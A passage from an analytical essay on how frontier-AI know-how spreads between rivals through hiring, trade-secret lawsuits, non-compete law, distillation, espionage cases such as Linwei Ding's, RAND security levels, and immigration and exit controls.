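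Two people named in Wallstreetcn's article seem to have taken their know-how with them to a rival. Zhou Chang had worked at Alibaba on multimodal pretraining, or training a model on images and video as well as text. He joined ByteDance in the second half of 2024 and, according to the article, made rapid progress that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's popular video generator. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 models, joined Moonshot AI in 2026 and co-wrote the technical report on its K3 model. People in the industry told 36Kr that he mainly worked on the later training that makes a model good at coding tasks, which is Zhipu's strong point.

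In both cases, the new employer made progress in the newcomer's own field. A recipe from the old company would explain that, but so would the newcomer's ability, or a decision by the new employer to invest heavily in the field, including by making the hire. Much of the article also relies on headhunters and unnamed employees as sources.

Companies can also try to piece together a rival's method by hiring several of its employees, which makes sense if no one person knows the whole method. An employee of one large model developer told 36Kr that the company was using ByteDance's data operation as a template and hiring people from there post by post, at double their pay. ByteDance itself hired an experienced leader from a rival. In 2025, it put Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on the Gemini models, in charge of Seed. His predecessor was a senior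 engineer who knew search, advertising and recommendation systems but had not trained large models when he took the job.

### How long a secret lasts

How soon a secret reaches a rival through hiring depends on how many people know it and how often they move. Suppose n people know a method, and each moves to a rival at a rate of m per year, independently of the others. Together they make an average of nm moves a year, so the average wait for the first move is 1/(nm) years. If five people know the method and each moves at a rate of 10 percent a year, the average wait is 1/(5 × 0.1) = 2 years. With 40 people it is three months, and with 400 it is nine days.

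Individual waits vary a lot around these averages. The chance that nobody has moved after t years is e^(−nmt), so a method that five people know has a 39 percent chance of leaving within a year, and one that 40 people know has a 98 percent chance.

If only a few people understand the most important methods, leaks are rarer, but each person who leaves takes more. Suppose one company has five people who each know 80 useful methods, and another has 400 people who each know one. If a tenth of the staff at each company leave for rivals every year, both companies leak 40 methods a year on average. The larger company leaks one method about every nine days, while the smaller one leaks 80 at once about every two years. A front-runner that relies on a few people could therefore keep its lead for a long time and then lose much of it when one of them resigns.

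The model treats the rate of moves as fixed, but bidding changes it. A rival can identify and approach five people more easily than 400. If its offers raise each person's rate to 50 percent a year, the average wait falls from two years to under five months. Interviews shorten it further, because people often talk to several companies before accepting a job.

People also leave in groups, as Ruoming Pang's colleagues did at Apple. If the same number of people move in groups of four instead of one at a time, the rival waits four times as long on average for the first arrival, but it then gets four people who can check one another's memories.

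A method stays secret longer when nobody knows all of it. Suppose it has three parts, each known to a different group of five people, and a rival takes two years on average to hire someone from any given group. The rival needs someone from every group, so the average wait for the full method is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) years, or about three years and eight months. A company can divide knowledge this way by telling its staff less, but its own research will suffer.

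The second leak usually comes sooner than the first because more people know the method. If the first person to leave teaches it to 20 new colleagues, 25 people know it instead of five. If 10 percent of them change companies each year, the next move comes after about five months on average. Some of these moves will be between the two companies that already have the method, but others will take it to a third.

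### What courts have made of it

A company that sues over trade secrets has to describe what it thinks its competitor took, so lawsuits are one of the few public records of know-how moving between rivals. Lawyers told Law360 that AI companies are turning to such suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have relatively little other intellectual property protection (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*).

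The best-known dispute concerns Xuechen Li, one of the first engineers at Elon Musk's xAI, which sued him in August 2025. According to the complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li quit three days after selling about $7 million of xAI shares. xAI also said he had admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets about its chatbot Grok and trying to cover his tracks. Li denies wrongdoing.

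Within days, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from communicating about generative AI with anyone at OpenAI, where he had accepted a job. The order would last until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his possession had been deleted, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI withdrew the offer.

That September, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" and had directed or encouraged them to steal confidential information, including source code (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit*, 2025). Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again.

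xAI alleged that several employees had left at around the same time, talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted app Signal, and downloaded xAI material while negotiating their offers. The trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that the case lacked any allegation that OpenAI had received the secrets, built them into its systems or made anyone's job depend on handing them over. Tishler also notes that xAI's early success against Li hurt its case against OpenAI, because Li never started work there and xAI therefore had no basis for saying that OpenAI had used anything he took.

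xAI's second attempt focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, which Li understood, and wanted the secrets of Grok 4. Lin replied that employers routinely ask candidates about past work. If that were enough to imply theft, she reasoned, any employer who asked could face liability. She dismissed the suit in June 2026 without leave to amend, and xAI filed notice of an appeal in July, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) records.

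xAI's separate suit against Li was still open at the time of the June ruling. He has also faced an FBI investigation. If the FBI proves that he stole trade secrets for OpenAI's benefit, Tishler says in comments that appear in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, xAI would have a government-backed record of the theft. The remaining question would then be what OpenAI knew and when.

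Lin decided only that xAI had not alleged enough, so her rulings leave open whether any know-how reached OpenAI. A trial would not easily settle that either. Tishler points out that when a competitor starts calling your customers soon after hiring your salesperson, you can see that it is using your customer list. Outsiders cannot easily see whether a stolen method went into a language model. The allegations before the court concern copied files and a job presentation. A researcher who only remembers which experiments failed leaves even less evidence, although according to the scarcity claim her memory is the most valuable thing a rival can get.

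Apple has had more success against OpenAI in a dispute about hardware. According to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*, Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that Tang Tan, a former Apple vice-president who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told job candidates still at Apple to bring parts and prototypes to "show and tell" interviews. At a hearing in October, the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple and issue an injunction. The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple* reported that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination. OpenAI denies the allegations.

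In November, OpenAI countersued Apple. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, OpenAI said that 400 people had left Apple to join it, and that Apple had rehired someone who had learned about an unreleased device during six months at OpenAI. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that Apple denies the counterclaims. If both companies' accounts are right, employees took secrets in both directions. Prototypes and design files are much easier to present in court than someone's memory of a training run.

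Even a failed lawsuit can discourage people from moving to a rival. Li lost his job offer before any court had decided whether he stole anything, and OpenAI accuses Apple of suing partly to intimidate employees who might leave.

### California and London

Most of these disputes arise in California because most of the companies are there. California law also makes it unusually easy to join a competitor. A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for an employer's rivals for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, under a rule that is now section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code.

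In many places outside California, an employer can try to block a move by arguing that its former employee would inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. This argument, known as inevitable disclosure, is close to a legal version of the argument from tacit knowledge. California's courts reject inevitable disclosure. Tishler cites *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), in which the court reasoned that the doctrine would in effect turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete. Californian employers therefore have to prove that someone actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret, not just that they were likely to use it.

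The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley pulled ahead of the technology companies around Route 128, near Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there found it harder to take their knowledge to a competitor. Californian companies lost more secrets to their neighbours but also learned more from them, and Gilson thought the region gained on balance.

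Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested part of this argument in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*. They found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to Silicon Valley's, which suggests that state law matters. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so the law alone does not produce job-hopping. The study measured only job changes, so the claim that they spread knowledge still depends on Gilson's argument.

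British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer needs to protect a legitimate interest. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses such clauses to stop departing staff from joining competitors for months, and some senior researchers must spend a full year on paid "garden leave", according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules*. A former employee complained that nobody wants to sign someone who can only start in a year, which they called "forever in AI".

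Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director now at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him in despair every week about notice periods and non-competes. ITC.ua's *Google pays salaries to AI engineers for a year after dismissal* reports that, according to another former employee, colleagues were thinking of moving from London to California to avoid the clauses. De Freitas was speaking as a competitor who might hire these people, but the clauses evidently worry some of the staff they cover.

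In the waiting-time model, a compulsory year of garden leave adds a year to every wait. The average rises from two years to three for a method that five people know, and from nine days to a year and nine days for one that 400 people know. Garden leave therefore makes the greatest difference, proportionally, to widely shared know-how, which would otherwise spread almost at once. Know-how can also lose value during the leave. If a method loses half its value every six months, only a quarter is left after the year.

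These clauses can also make it harder for the company that uses them to recruit. A researcher with offers from London and San Francisco may choose San Francisco because a job there will be easier to leave.

### How else rivals learn

Rivals often catch up without hiring anyone from the leader. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI cites both cases as evidence that companies can reconstruct a breakthrough from public information. The AlphaFold case is stronger evidence, because frontier developers frequently hire from one another and some know-how about reasoning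 models may have spread that way.

A company can also learn from a rival's model through distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. One smaller model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent on a competition-mathematics test, compared with 79.8 percent for R1 itself. Epoch AI warns that such results may overstate these models' abilities, because developers can tune them to particular tests, but it still considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how companies with little compute could keep up.

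The waiting-time model can also include these other routes. Suppose a rival would learn a method through them at a random time, after six months on average. As before, the method loses half its value every six months, and the people who know it move at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| People who know the method | Average wait for the first move | Chance that a move comes before the other routes | Average share of value left at the first move |
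|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 years | 20% | 27% |
| 40 | 3 months | 67% | 74% |
| 400 | 9 days | 95% | 97% |

Hiring matters most for spreading know-how that is already common inside a company. In the first row, where only five people know a method, rivals will probably learn it some other way before one of the five leaves, and what that person brings will be largely out of date. This counts against the view that scarce researchers are the main channel of diffusion.

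There are two arguments that the five matter. The first is that rivals can target them with large offers, which shortens the wait. The second is that the other routes may never reveal some of what they know. Rivals can learn what a model can do from its answers, but not which training methods its developers tried and abandoned. If a researcher's most valuable knowledge is a long record of failures, hiring may be the only practical way to get it, and that knowledge may also stay useful longer than a particular trick.

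Know-how, whatever its source, is of little use to a company that can't afford the compute to apply it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, and Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a gap of that size. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply import the results they need. This evidence isn't decisive, because a company that skips old experiments may spend the savings on new ones.

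The spread of capabilities also depends on which way researchers move. Some leave OpenAI for smaller developers such as Mistral, but others move from smaller developers to larger ones, and the richest companies can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, pay at the two American companies is about twice as high.

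A leader that hires from its followers may extend its lead by learning ways to use less compute, which companies with few chips have good reason to look for. If two companies exchange equal numbers of people, the follower probably learns more, because the leader's staff have more to teach it. But the numbers may not be equal.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones reflects the combined effect of all these routes. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in 2024 and, on a different measure, at about three months in 2025. In 2026, it described the lag as roughly constant over time, even though the gap in training compute had grown.

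A constant lag means that followers copy or rediscover advances about as fast as leaders make them. The figure can't show how much of this is due to hiring, because many open models come from Chinese companies that also use distillation and do original research. Still, a lag of months limits how much the rarest secrets can matter, since followers who catch up that quickly cannot be waiting two years for one of five people to resign. Either such secrets get out faster than the simple model predicts, or followers manage without them. However, the lag may understate the leaders' advantage, because a company can keep its most powerful models to itself.

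### What happens to leads, and to safety

Hiring should shorten leads most among the large American companies. They have enough compute to use what they learn, they are close enough in ability that saving one experiment can change which company is ahead, and many of their researchers work in California. In the earlier example, a new researcher saved her employer four and a half months. If that company had been six months behind, it would now be six weeks behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model the front-runner could be only a quarter as cautious as before. This assumes that the follower lacked only the right design, so real hires will usually shorten the lead by less.

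Expecting leaks can also make companies rush. A company that thinks a competitor will have its method within three months has a reason to release a product first, even if it could have used the extra months for testing. That reason is weaker if the competitor would need a long time to train a model using the method.

Safety methods also spread through hiring. A researcher may know how to test a model for dangerous abilities, or which training techniques made an earlier model look safer without making it so, which helps a new employer avoid the same mistake. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published a method for training AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly as a contribution to safety. Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Anyone could read the paper, but they already knew from experience how to make the method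 work.

Companies have less reason to keep safety methods secret than capability methods, since a rival's safer model does them little harm, and publication may spread safety methods before any researcher changes jobs. Getting a new employer to use them is harder. A company can profit immediately from a cheaper way to train a model, but it may hire a testing expert and then give her two days before a release when she needs two months. Methods that make the same tests quicker are therefore especially useful in a close race, because a company can adopt them without falling behind.

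## Espionage aimed at researchers and what they know

A company that hires a rival's researcher gets what she knew on the day she left, and her old employer knows she has gone. A spy's source can stay in her job and keep passing on what she learns. Know-how goes out of date, and a source still inside the company a year later can describe the methods that have replaced the old ones.

If the scarcity claim is true, states have a strong reason to spy on researchers. A few hundred people would hold the knowledge that decides who leads, and because little of it is written down, a spy who copied a company's files would miss most of it. A state would gain more by recruiting, pressuring or eavesdropping on one of these people. This argument also assumes that the state has enough chips and engineers to use what it learns, and that the unwritten knowledge can be understood second-hand.

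Such spying would cost little compared with what companies offer to hire researchers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, uses a scale with five classes of attacker. In the second-highest class, a leading intelligence service has about 100 specialists working for a year and spends up to $10 million on one operation. That maximum is a twentieth of the package that Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang. The most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. If there are 300 key researchers and one state used all these operations against them, it could target each researcher about once every three years.

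### Weights, files, conversations and people

A spy can target model weights, code and documents, conversations, or the researchers themselves. Whoever copies a model's weights can run the model at once without paying to train it, but learns only a little about how to build the next one. Code and internal documents reveal more about how to build a model, though they often leave out the reasons for a team's choices. Conversations can reveal those reasons, and some valuable ideas are short enough to explain in one. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design, could leak through an overheard phone call. A researcher can provide more than any recording, because she can answer questions and work on problems that her employer never had.

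Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that methods can be worth more than any single model because a developer can reuse them in successive generations of models. But a stolen method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. By their figures, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and developers have been increasing their training compute about fivefold a year. If the two effects multiply, effective compute at the frontier grows about 15-fold a year, and a state with g times less effective compute is roughly 12 × ln(g)/ln(15) months behind.

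A state that has as many chips as the leader but uses year-old methods is behind by a factor of three, or about five months. A state that also has only a tenth of the chips is behind by a factor of 30, or about 15 months. Stealing all the leader's current methods would gain either state five months, so the first would catch up and the second would still be ten months behind. The actual gain is probably smaller, because the threefold figure covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and includes published methods that nobody needs to steal.

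Stolen weights, by contrast, bring both states level with the leader on the day of the theft, provided they have the chips to run the model, but the gap opens again as the leader improves. In effect, the thief has stolen the compute that someone else paid for to train the model. If compute decides the race, weights are the most valuable target, followed by files about how to build and run large data centres. If a few hundred researchers set the pace, as the scarcity claim holds, the most valuable targets are the researchers themselves, and then their conversations.

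The second premise, that unwritten knowledge still makes sense second-hand, is harder to satisfy than it looks. The laser builders Harry Collins studied needed contact with someone who had built a working laser. If a researcher's skill is like that, a state can't acquire it by recording her meetings and has to recruit her instead. An idea simple enough to overhear is just as easy for colleagues to learn, so it won't stay with a few people for long. The argument works best for knowledge that nobody has written down but that anyone who has it could explain in half an hour, such as which experiments failed.

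### What the courts have established about Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding took more than 2,000 pages containing secrets about Google's custom chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

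In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned half of the verdict, acquitting Ding on all seven espionage counts. He had ruled before the trial that economic espionage does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported. But prosecutors did have to prove that Ding knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and Chhabria found that the evidence fell short. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. The evidence suggested only that, months after the thefts, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

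The seven theft convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had done. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In October, the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding was appealing against his conviction at the time, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. The sanctions do not revive the espionage counts.

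Prosecutors have proved that Ding stole trade secrets, but not that he spied for China. It is also unclear whether the files helped anyone. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

Nobody has described Ding as a key researcher, and his case shows that an insider can be a risk without being one. The files he took fit the compute view better than the scarcity claim, because they describe data-centre systems and how to get the most out of very large numbers of chips. However, a document he circulated for his company advertised experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform, so he evidently expected investors to pay for what he had learned as well as what he had copied, though if experience had been enough, he would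 have had little reason to take 2,000 pages.

### The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer at OpenAI. The Justice Department alleges that he planted a covert recording device in an executive conference room that he had no permission to enter, according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026). The department says he entered the room on 5 October and that agents found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identity card. OpenAI has dismissed him, but no court has ruled on the allegations. Geo News reports no plea or response from Alfozan and no link to any state. He is a Saudi national, but that is not evidence that a government was involved.

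OpenAI said it had "no indications" so far that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover conversation, which a recorder in a meeting room would pick up. If the allegations are true, someone was after conversation rather than files, which is closer to what the scarcity claim predicts. But executives discuss deals, hiring and product launches as well as research, and nothing public shows what the person who placed the device hoped to hear. Alfozan is also not known to be a key researcher.

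Two cases are too few to show which targets spies prefer, and prosecutions are a skewed sample because they favour spying that leaves records a jury can examine, such as copying thousands of pages. A researcher who explains a failed experiment over dinner leaves no such records, so successful spying of the kind the scarcity claim predicts would rarely reach a court. That makes the claim hard to refute, but the absence of such cases isn't evidence for it.

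### Five levels of security

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The 2026 report keeps the levels and adds measures to protect methods and know-how. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds to protect know-how |
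|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Monitoring of important computers and networks |
| 2 | One professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; security training; exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments; screening of new staff; monitoring for unusual behaviour |
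| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's help | Rules on foreign travel; reporting of relationships; remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Government-style clearances; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

The same level of security is harder to reach for know-how than for weights. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, while know-how is in chat messages, on screens and in people's memories. A speaker in *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, expects developers to stop storing weights on researchers' laptops. IFP, an American think tank, has published a plan for a national effort to reach level 5, the top level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a detailed standard for AI data centres. If such work succeeds, stealing weights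 will become harder, and a state that still wants to catch up will have more reason to approach the staff.

The main defence of know-how is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the secrets they need. If Google had given every engineer access to less, a thief could have taken less, whatever his motives. Compartmentalisation also makes a recruited insider less useful, because a spy then has to reach someone in every group, as does a rival trying to hire the knowledge away.

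Protecting staff, as distinct from watching them, includes making sure that someone threatened by a foreign intelligence service can tell her employer without losing her job. The people under the most pressure will keep quiet if they expect a report to end their careers. RAND's level 2 includes protected ways to report wrongdoing, and level 4 requires staff to report certain relationships.

The 20 experts that RAND consulted considered spying through people the most serious threat to know-how. This somewhat supports the argument from scarcity, but the experts were judging what attackers could do rather than counting known cases. The group included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one expert in AI research, so it was better placed to judge the threats than to say how much the defences would slow research.

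### How secrecy slows the people it protects

RAND's experts mostly agreed that strong security is expensive. Those from the intelligence world considered measures such as shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the measures were worth the money.

The dispute depends on how likely theft is, how much it would reduce the front-runner's lead, and how much security measures slow research. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year of a theft that would cut the lead by three months. The expected loss is 0.6 months a year. Security measures that prevented every theft but slowed research by 5 percent would also reduce the lead by 0.6 months a year. A greater slowdown would shrink the lead more than theft is expected to. If thefts are more likely or more damaging, the company can justify a greater slowdown.

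Internal secrecy slows research partly because teams repeat one another's mistakes. A team that isn't told about another team's failed experiments will waste as much time on them as an uninformed rival would.

At level 5, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. This conflict is worse if a few hundred researchers set the pace, because the people who choose the experiments need to see the whole system. Their knowledge makes them the most valuable targets for a spy, but a company that tells them less to protect itself loses part of the reason for employing them.

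A small group is easier to protect. A company can afford to give 50 people close protection, secure places to work and help when someone threatens them, but it could hardly do the same for 4,000. This helps only if the company knows which 50 people matter, and it probably would not have included Ding. Singling people out also shows a spy whom to approach.

Secrecy can also hide safety problems. If only a few people are allowed to see a test result, fewer can notice that it is alarming or object to a release. Rules on sensitive information also give a company grounds to dismiss staff. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers by saying they had broken such rules, Geo News reported. Even when a dismissal is justified, colleagues with a real concern may become more careful about whom they tell.

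### Suspicion and the China Initiative

Strict vetting leaves a company with fewer people it can hire. An American security clearance generally requires citizenship, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. If half of 300 key researchers could not get clearance, companies that required it would have to compete for the other 150. This would be tolerable if companies could find good replacements, but they can't if only a few hundred researchers are able to set the pace of AI.

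Vetting also flags many innocent people when spies are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 employees is a spy, and a screening programme flags 90 percent of spies and 2 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 employees, it would flag an average of 0.9 spies and about 20 innocent people, so about 96 percent of those flagged would be innocent. If screeners are quicker to suspect people born in China, most of the additional people wrongly flagged will be Chinese-born.

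The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows how damaging such suspicion can be. The department started it in 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft that benefited China. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021), an MIT Technology Review investigation, identified 77 cases. Only about a quarter included a charge under the law against economic espionage and trade-secret theft, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Prosecutors charged many of the academics with failing to disclose ties to China. Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, was arrested in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

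The Biden administration ended the programme in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese espionage in other ways. The Wire China describes Ding's case as exactly the kind the department then wanted to focus on, since it involved the alleged theft of important technology from a major company. The courts' treatment of the case suggests that this narrower approach can work for theft, but that proving a link to a government remains difficult.

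*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Publication records also showed a steady rise in the number of such scientists moving back to China. The survey had no comparable results from before the China Initiative began in 2018, and Chinese universities were offering better posts over the same years, so the study can't show how much of the fear and departures the Initiative caused.

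*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides a better comparison, though it concerns a parallel set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. After the investigations, American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, especially when productivity was measured by the influence of their papers. Both studies cover academics, who depend on public grants. Staff at AI companies don't, but they can also lose a job or a visa if they come under suspicion, and some could earn more elsewhere.

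An AI researcher who leaves the country takes her knowledge with her, and may do so lawfully. Suppose 100 people know a method and each moves to a company in China at a rate of 1 percent a year. The average wait for the first move is one year. If a policy that puts researchers under suspicion doubles the rate, the wait falls to six months, and the leak the policy was meant to prevent happens sooner. If only a few hundred researchers set the pace of AI, the United States also loses someone it cannot soon replace.

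Limits on access avoid some of this harm because they can depend on a person's job instead of their birthplace. A company that restricts a training recipe to the 20 people who use it does not have to guess which of its other employees might be disloyal. It still has to trust the 20, and if the scarcity claim is right, many of them will be too important to its work to exclude.

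## Immigration and exit controls as strategic tools

If only a few hundred people set the pace of frontier AI, governments can change the race by deciding who may enter and who may leave. A researcher who moves between two companies in San Francisco keeps her work and know-how in the country, but if she moves abroad, her government loses both and a rival state may gain them.

If 180 key researchers work in one country and 120 in another, the gap is 60. If 15 of them then move from the smaller group to the larger, the groups become 195 and 105, and the gap grows to 90. Each move changes the gap by two because one country loses a researcher and the other gains one. If the larger country had trained 15 new researchers instead, the gap would have grown only to 75. A country that turns away a researcher from its rival therefore gives up twice as much change in the gap as it would by failing to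 train one.

A researcher's move counts twice, as a gain for the larger country and a loss for the smaller one, only if the smaller country can't replace the researcher. If it finds substitutes who are 40 percent as good, it loses only 0.6 of a researcher per move, and 15 moves widen the gap by 24 instead of 30. If the substitutes are fully as good, the gap grows by 15, the same as if the larger country had trained 15 researchers at home. So border policy loses half of its strategic value if the scarcity claim is false.

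A wider gap doesn't automatically make the race safer, because a hostile state that falls far behind may use AI it has not made safe.

### The few hundred and the next few thousand

Policies such as visas for extraordinary ability, offers to named individuals and exit bans affect people who are already key researchers, and can change the balance within months. Student visas and general work visas mostly affect people who might become key researchers years later.

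Suppose 3,000 foreign students a year start AI-related doctorates in the larger country, and one in 200, or 15 a year, eventually becomes a key researcher. If new rules keep out a third of the students, the country loses five future key researchers from each year's intake. If students need seven years to reach that level, the rules have no effect for the first seven years, but after ten the country is 15 key researchers short. That is as many as moved in the first example, and if the students went to the rival instead, the rival has also gained 15. A government can therefore ignore student visas if it expects the race to be over in five years, but not if it expects the race to last for 20.

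The distinction isn't absolute. The Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) points out that a country's number of AI workers is fixed only in the very short run, since people also switch into AI from other fields.

### Where leading researchers come from and where they work

The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, traced the careers of researchers with papers at the NeurIPS conference. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for where they grew up.

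| NeurIPS authors | First degree in China | First degree in the US | Working in China | Working in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 20% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | 47% | 18% | 28% | 42% |

Among the authors MacroPolo ranked in the top 2 percent in 2022, 57 percent worked in the United States and 12 percent in China, so the American advantage was larger at the top. But that advantage depended heavily on immigrants. Of the 2022 authors at American institutions, 38 percent had a first degree from China and 37 percent from the United States. The figures predate most of the hiring boom and count conference authors rather than key researchers.

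American doctoral training in AI also depends on non-citizens. They earned 59 percent of AI-related doctorates from American universities in 2022, compared with 11 percent of bachelor's degrees, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. China already produced more AI-related doctorates than the United States, and its number was growing faster.

Most of the foreign researchers have stayed in the United States. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Closing America's Front Door* that three-quarters of the international students who earned American doctorates in science or engineering between 2017 and 2019 still lived in the country in 2023. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did six years later.

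That is a departure rate of about 2.3 percent a year. If 38 percent of the larger country's 180 key researchers came from the smaller one, they would number about 68. At this rate, one or two would leave each year, and it would take nearly ten years for 15 to leave. But the rate counts every researcher equally, and Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind to run ByteDance's Seed division, probably mattered more to ByteDance than a dozen junior returnees would have.

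China also depends less on returnees than it once did. Zegart and Johnston (2025) found in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. The United States can't slow such a team by refusing visas, but it might weaken the team by offering visas that draw its researchers away.

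### China's controls on leaving

For years, Beijing has restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms. It has now begun to do the same with AI staff at private companies.

In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going. Some AI engineers at private companies already had to report their travel plans, though they did not always need permission.

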